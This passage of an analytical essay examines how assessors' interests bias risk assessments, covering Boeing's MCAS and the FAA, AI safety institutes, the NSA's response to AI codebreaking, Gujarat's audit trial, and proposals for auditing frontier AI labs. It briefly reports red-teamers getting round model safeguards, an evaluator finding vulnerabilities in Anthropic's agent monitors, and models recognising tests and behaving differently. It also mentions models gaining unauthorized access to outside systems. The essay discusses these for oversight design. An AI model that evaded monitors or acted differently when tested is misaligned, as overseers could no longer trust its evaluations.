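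Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

Official inquiries disagreed about how far delegation was to blame. In October 2019, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough, and saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did work on the FAA's behalf. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded that delegation was effective and should continue. In September 2020, Democratic staff of the House transportation committee blamed Boeing for faulty assumptions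 and concealment, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight".

The House investigators obtained a November 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did work on the FAA's behalf. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. This is good evidence of pressure, but it does not show that anyone approved a design they thought unsafe. Government employment may not remove the problem, since 34% of respondents in a later survey of the FAA's own safety staff named fear of retribution as a reason people did not report safety issues, though the question was different.

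In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how MCAS worked. The company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation, and a jury later acquitted one of the pilots. An agency that depends on a company's account can repeat a false claim in good faith.

Weeks after the first crash, the FAA did its own analysis and estimated that the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. It did not ground the planes while Boeing worked on the software, so its worst error at that point was arguably its decision to let them fly rather than its assessment of the risk.

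The FAA acted faster after the public blamed it for the crashes. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 planes the next day, although nobody had died. This fits the prediction that blame makes an agency more cautious, but the FAA may simply have learned from its mistake.

### Capture and the value of closeness

Critics often call such failures capture, meaning that a regulator or evaluator has come to serve the interests of those it oversees. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define the term more strictly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), applying it only when an industry deliberately and repeatedly shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

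On this definition, a bad assessment is not enough to prove capture. The AEC favoured nuclear power largely because Congress had told it to. The case for capture is stronger with the FAA, because Boeing misled it and the industry had lobbied for more delegation, but the FAA also used Boeing's engineers partly because its budget was tight. In 2019 its acting head said that doing all the certification work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year.

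Closeness to industry also gives a regulator better information. A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows the trade-off. The average squared error of an estimate is

bias² + (random error)²

where random error is the typical size of the mistakes that fall on both sides. Suppose a regulator that keeps its distance has no bias but a random error of 10 points, because it sees little evidence. Its average squared error is 100. A regulator with staff inside the company has a random error of only 4 points but rates the danger 5 points too low. Its average squared error is 25 + 16 = 41, so it is the more accurate of the two. It keeps that advantage until its bias exceeds about 9 points.

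The calculation treats overestimates and underestimates as equally harmful, so it rates the close regulator too favorably if an underestimate can kill people. Bommasani and colleagues advised California to "trust but verify", using the industry's expertise while having independent parties check its safety claims. In the calculation, this would keep the random error small and make the bias easier to detect.

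### AI institutes in London, Washington and Brussels

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and both have since renamed theirs. The table compares their mandates with that of the European Union's AI Office.

| Body | Mandate | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (renamed February 2025) | Study serious risks, especially to security; no longer covers bias or freedom of speech | Voluntary agreements |
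| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (renamed June 2025) | Test models, serve as industry's main contact in government, and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology | Voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office (founded 2024) | Enforce the rules for general-purpose models and also promote European AI | Legal power to demand information and access |

CAISI's new mandate gives it a clear reason to flatter American companies, and it also needs their cooperation. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to provide models with few or no guardrails, and that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted similar terms in 2024.

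Staff also move between the institutes and the labs. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic after she left in 2025. Few people outside the labs know how to test frontier models, so an institute that refused to hire from the labs would probably do worse work.

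CAISI's best-known early assessment, from September 2025, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed American models in performance and security. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The findings pleased the US government, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as proof that American AI dominates.

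A promoter would want that result, but it may also be correct. CAISI later ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro using nine widely used public benchmarks and an internal test called PortBench, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Outsiders can repeat the public tests, so bias could more easily affect CAISI's choice of benchmarks and the internal test. Comparing its rankings with those of testers in a country that makes neither set of models would help show whether they are biased.

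In August 2025 Wired reported that American officials had withheld an October 2024 study in which outside researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. According to Wired's sources, officials feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. As with the WASH-740 update, people outside the agency could not use the results, but here the government's politics seem to have mattered more than the industry's wishes.

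The British institute has published more unwelcome results. The UK government has courted AI companies, and it signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic on the day it announced the institute's new name. Yet in December 2025 the institute reported that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. This counts against the prediction that an institute will understate risks if its government promotes AI. However, the finding may not have displeased ministers much, because dangerous models also justify having an institute.

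The EU AI Office's mandate most resembles that of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), because the office must both enforce rules on AI companies and help European AI grow. But most frontier labs are American, so leniency would often help Europe's competitors. The European Commission's power to fine the makers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so there is little enforcement record to judge.

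### The NSA and AI that breaks codes

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own secrets, so AI that finds weaknesses in encryption affects both of its main jobs. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that at least three labs told the NSA and CAISI that progress on the relevant mathematics was much faster than expected. The labs had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

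The NSA then asked them to pause. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story citing two anonymous sources, reports that Anthropic had paused such work in October and that Google's had almost stopped in November. The sources said OpenAI had paused too, though VandeHei thought it unclear whether every lab had complied. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users could do, and give the agency a "first look" at significant findings.

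There is a good security reason for this. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and an attack method that leaks in the meantime could expose bank records, military messages and much else. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the labs' work. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but that both companies would replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

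The NSA also has an institutional reason, because its standing rests partly on breaking codes that nobody else can, and companies with better tools would threaten that role. A first look could let it exploit a weakness before anyone fixed it. The agency may already have known about these weaknesses, but *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that only people with access to classified information can say. Many cryptographers distrust the agency, in part because documents leaked in 2013 indicated that it had planted a flaw in an official standard for generating random numbers.

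The NSA's public statements do not show an obvious bias. In its own notice of December 2, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat", while British officials saw "no immediate threat" (Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Both can be true, and the NSA also signed a joint statement that day saying that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, explain that the more urgent notice was for the owners of classified and military systems. Those owners need to keep secrets for decades, and adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. Edoardo Persichetti, an outside cryptographer, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

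If the NSA had wanted only to protect its eavesdropping, it should have played down the danger, because its targets can also read public warnings and change their encryption. The White House also had its own security worries. In June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The two offices that made the request do not break codes. Neither fact explains why the NSA would need to see new findings first.

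Capture by the labs is a poor explanation, because an agency that served its supplier would be unlikely to ask it to stop valuable research. The NSA does depend on the labs, however. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, Anthropic's Mythos was supposedly the only short-term option for the agency's classified networks, because it could run on older chips.

The companies' views also suit their interests. In their statement, they argue that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. Soghoian similarly told Reuters that foreign labs would do whatever American ones could not. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If the same gap applies to cryptography, the pause has used up about two thirds of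 the lead. But even if the policy fails, its purpose may still be honest. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to make such decisions.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. In the model of a distorted report described earlier, this secrecy lowers the penalty for departing from the evidence, since few people can check the agency's reasoning.

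The NSA's files probably contain some of the evidence that could separate the two motives. An inspector with the right clearance could find out whether the agency knew of the weaknesses before the labs reported them, and whether it was using them. The inspector could also give the same findings to mathematicians at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards and has no codebreaking mission. If they independently recommended the same restrictions, the security reason would look much stronger.

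Later events should also help show the NSA's motive. If the NSA gets its first look and mainly wants to protect the public, it should quickly pass each weakness on to the people who can fix it. Holding back weaknesses it could use against foreign targets would suggest that it was guarding its own role. The restrictions should also loosen as important systems adopt the new encryption, which a June 2026 executive order requires for the government's most valuable systems by 2030 and 2031. If the NSA still insisted on clearances and a first look at attacks on the old encryption after that, guarding its own role would be the more likely reason.

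## Arrangements meant to reduce the distortion

Governments and companies can weaken the influence of interests that nobody can remove, such as the NSA's interest in breaking codes or a lab's interest in its share price. They can change who pays the assessor, who runs the tests, who gets to disagree, what readers learn about the assessor's stake, and whether anyone later scores the judgement for accuracy. The naval war games of the 1920s and the Air Force's separate missile division worked partly in this way, but nobody can know how those decades would have gone without them. Researchers have run proper comparisons for a few other arrangements.

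### Paying auditors from a common pool

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most of these plants hired a private firm, which measured their air and water pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates, but plants could still pick whoever gave them the best report. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, and some auditors probably never took the readings.

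*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, run with the board. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the new system and chose each of those plants' auditors at random. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

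Towards the end, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings put 73% of the plants just under the limit, but the engineers' readings put only 19% there. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%.

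The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network to which the economists belong, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The board had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial.

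In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. Each firm's training and beliefs were the same in both places, so this supports the interest view more strongly than any of the historical cases do. But the low price of the old audits suggests much of the misreporting was deliberate. The same reforms might reduce sincere bias less, since Moore's advisers favoured their clients even on a fixed fee.

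The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. Without random assignment, plants would keep rehiring lenient auditors, and without the repeat visits, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Paying auditors for accuracy seems to have helped on its own, because reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, but the researchers did not randomize its timing.

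Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials any choice over who audits whom. As of 2019 it had not introduced the repeat visits, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Two other states studied the scheme but made no changes. Random assignment should still weaken an auditor's motive to please a plant, but without repeat visits the board has few ways to catch an auditor who does so anyway.

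### An independent office for testing weapons

In 1983, Congress tried to keep the armed services honest about their weapons by creating an independent Pentagon office, the office of operational test and evaluation, with power over how the services test those weapons. It acted after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed in tests. In 1986, after unrealistic tests of the Bradley armoured vehicle, Congress added a requirement to fire live ammunition at new equipment, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO.

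The services still run most of the tests, but the office oversees their test plans and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that a weapon's builders and managers may not tell you whether it was tested properly. An office like this might have questioned the Bureau of Ordnance's decision to test a naval gun on dry land.

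However, the office belongs to the department whose programmes it can embarrass. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, writing in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office had 94 people and would keep 46, a cut of about half. Authorized civilian posts fell by about three quarters, from 126 to 30.

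A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. They now oversee 173 programmes, down from 265, though GAO notes that several factors contributed to the drop. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

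The public can also see less. By the end of July 2026, the office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). That presumably includes the report it issued in March. The letter's signers wanted to reverse the cuts, so they had reason to emphasize the damage, but most of their figures come from GAO. They also cite GAO's concern that the services may be using a fast-track route to avoid testing. Only 15 of about 110 fast-track efforts were on the office's list.

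Hegseth may be right that some of the office's work duplicated the services' own. But as of May 2026 the Pentagon had given no analysis to support the cuts, and the office had missed Congress's deadline for a report on their effects, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

### Team B and the devil's advocate

Another remedy is to give the evidence to people who disagree with the official assessment. In the mid-1970s, critics accused the CIA of underestimating the Soviet missile build-up. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let three panels of outsiders see the agency's secret evidence and write rival estimates. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and examined Soviet strategic aims.

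Team B reasonably criticized the CIA's analysts for assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did, but it made large errors of its own. It predicted that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the actual number. It also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that the navy might therefore have deployed one in secret. A CIA review in 1989 found that even the official estimates had been exaggerating the pace of Soviet modernization since the mid-1970s, so Team B had pushed them in the wrong direction.

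The organizers had deliberately picked members who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did, and the Senate intelligence committee later concluded that this choice had largely determined the outcome. A rival panel is more useful if its members might reach either conclusion. Two panels with opposite leanings could also work, as averaging the estimates of the buyers' and sellers' advisers did in Moore's experiment.

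Organizations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's view. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues reported that groups found more solutions to a problem when one member sincerely disagreed than when a member only played devil's advocate. The next year Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues published an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tended to look for information that supported the option they already preferred. Including someone who really preferred another option reduced this tendency more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

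These were short exercises with nobody's career at stake. In a real organization, a sincere dissenter may stop speaking up or leave, as several safety researchers have left the labs. Appointing a devil's advocate at least gives someone permission to object, but a lab that wants sincere objections probably has to retain the people who disagree with it.

### Disclosing a stake

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased, even though disclosure is easy and seems to let readers correct for the bias. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly, with help from advisers who had studied it closely. Advisers who were paid more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser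 did not know about this incentive, and about $24 if the guesser did.

The guessers discounted the advice when they knew about the conflict, but by too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected a discount, or because the warning made them feel entitled to. More encouragingly, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later found that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, many avoided it if they would have to disclose it.

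Disclosure might therefore help most before an evaluator accepts a lab's money or terms. METR was honest in disclosing that Anthropic could edit METR's text on Mythos 5.2, but readers can't know how much to discount the findings because of it.

### Scoring forecasts

An assessor who gives a probability and a date can build up a public record of accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, which penalizes a forecaster by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*. The expected penalty is

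*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Only the term (*p* − *q*)² depends on what the forecaster states, so the forecaster does best by honestly stating *q*. Stating anything else adds the square of the gap to the expected penalty, as in the earlier model of a distorted report. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 30% chance that outsiders will get past a model's safeguards within 90 days, but announces 10%. Its expected penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.25. That difference would be lost in the noise of a single forecast, but would usually show over a hundred.

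In a study published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored about 28,000 forecasts by 284 political experts and found that many did little better than chance. Later tournaments identified a group, called superforecasters, who did much better. Scoring can show who forecasts well, but there is less evidence that it makes people with a large stake in the outcome more honest. A lab might accept a poor score in return for a successful launch, or forecast only the questions that suit it.

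Scoring also works badly for rare disasters. If the chance of a disaster is really 5% per release and a lab says 1%, it still has a 60% chance of getting through ten releases without one (0.95¹⁰). It would help to score forecasts of more frequent events, such as how many times models will gain unauthorized access to outside systems in the next six months.

### Two proposals for auditing frontier labs

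In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed auditing whole companies, including their security and internal use of AI, not just individual models. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they consider the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but this is not yet technically possible.

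Under this proposal, auditors would see more confidential material at the higher levels and would define their own criteria. The company could correct factual errors in the report and publish a redacted version, but its board would receive the full text. The company would apparently still choose its auditor, though standard terms would make it harder to shop for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies.

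The AI auditing proposal would create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. Congress created that board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, but companies kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly. Some of the AI proposal's authors work for evaluators or an AI insurer, which would gain business if more companies bought audits, though the nonprofit would also police those employers.

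Insurers could have a financial reason not to underrate AI risks. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes requiring the major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialized insurer they jointly own. An insurer that rated a lab's risk too low would charge too little and might have to pay for the damage. In other industries, however, insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.

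Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, focus more on access. They want evaluators to work inside a lab with the same access as employees who assess similar risks, and to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The lab could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the lab's board or, in time, to a government body.

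In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has committed to a continuing arrangement.

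Charnock and colleagues point to inspectors who work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. But those inspectors generally have legal authority, whereas a lab invites its evaluators and can stop inviting them. Charnock and colleagues' main recommendations call for terms on independence but do not specify who should pay. Working alongside a lab's staff for months could also make an evaluator loyal to the lab, although getting to know the client did not significantly increase bias in Moore's experiment.

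### Illinois's audit law

Illinois has gone further than any other state by requiring audits. Its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. From 2028, frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must have an independent audit every year. Neither California nor New York requires one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

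The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The act forbids either to have a financial interest in the other and bans tying payment to the result. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient, and the act doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict one. The act sets standards of competence for auditors but creates no body to check their work.

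Auditors may see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require them to read the material on site and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, but may redact it to protect trade secrets or security if it explains why. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may make the same redactions in their copy.

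The audit mainly checks whether a developer has followed the act and has good internal controls, so a lab could pass while underrating its models' risks. The act does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption is fair to people who make honest mistakes, but it also makes deliberate misstatement much easier to punish than motivated bias.

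### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees often know about a false statement long before an auditor arrives. SB 315 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. These employees can report to state or federal authorities or use the attorney general's hotline. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that these protections go beyond California's and that New York's law has none.

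The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Someone like Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not qualify, though Illinois's general whistleblower law could still help. An employee who only thinks a "low" rating should have been "moderate" might also struggle to show a specific danger. The act cannot protect the value of an employee's shares if a warning lowers their price.

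Whistleblowers are most useful against deliberate misstatement, because someone inside has seen a record that contradicts the public claim. If the whole team sincerely shares a bias, nobody may realize there is anything to report.

### A release assessment on the Gujarat model

A lab now sets its own danger thresholds, chooses most of the tests and interprets the results, sometimes with comments from an outsider it has invited. Under a system like Gujarat's, a public body would keep a list of qualified evaluators and pick one at random for each major release. The lab could reject the evaluator only for a conflict of interest. It would have to set its thresholds before the evaluator began, and the evaluator would choose the tests and write the report. The public body would decide on any redactions.

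Every large developer would pay into a common pool that funds assessments. In a hypothetical case where five developers each released four major models a year and assessing each one cost $3 million, the pool would need $60 million a year, or $12 million from each developer. From 2027, Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering SB 315, and it could collect money for audits in a similar way.

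A second team would repeat a fifth of the tests without telling the first team which ones. If an evaluator ran 50 tests and softened the results of five, repeating ten at random would catch at least one of the five about 69% of the time. Evaluators whose results matched the second team's would earn a bonus.

Some of this would work less well for AI than for pollution. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas only a few organizations can test frontier models and only a few labs build them. If each assessment were assigned at random to one of three evaluators, each evaluator would return to the same lab often enough for both to care about the relationship. Twenty assessments a year would also be too few to measure a modest bias.

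Labs' secrets are also more dangerous than those of textile plants. A second team doubles the number of outsiders who might leak a model's weights or a method of breaking encryption. The two teams could work on site, as SB 315 allows, but some findings would probably require security clearances, which even fewer evaluators have.

The most serious difficulty is that nobody has a settled measure of the harm a model might do. A second team can recount how often a model helps with a cyberattack, much as a second engineer can remeasure the particulates from a boiler, but it cannot check a judgement that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" in the same way. If pay depended on agreement about such judgements, evaluators would earn more by guessing what their colleagues thought, and a bias that both teams shared would look like accuracy. The bonus should therefore cover only results that someone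 can repeat, and not the overall risk rating, which should be left to judgement.

Even repeatable results can mislead if the subject behaves differently during a test. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters just for that day. The engineers avoided this by arriving unannounced. It is harder to test an AI model without its knowing, because it can often recognize a test from the content.

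Plants cut their pollution because they feared the regulator, but a $3 million fine means little to a company worth $1.5 trillion. More accurate assessments therefore might not make a lab's models safer unless regulators could also delay a release.

The table compares this design with the Illinois law and the two proposals for auditing labs.

| | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Illinois SB 315 | Gujarat model |
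|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The lab, under standard terms | The lab, as host | The lab | A public body, at random |
| Who pays | The lab, until a better model exists | No specific rule | The lab, whatever the result | A pool that all large labs fund |
| What the auditor may see | More at higher levels of assurance | What comparable employees see | Whatever the audit reasonably requires | Whatever the tests require, on site |
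| Who may edit the report | The lab may correct facts and redact | The evaluator, with narrow redactions by the lab | The lab may redact if it gives reasons | The evaluator, with redactions by the public body |
| Who checks the auditor | A nonprofit overseer | No separate body | No separate body | A second team that repeats a fifth of the tests |
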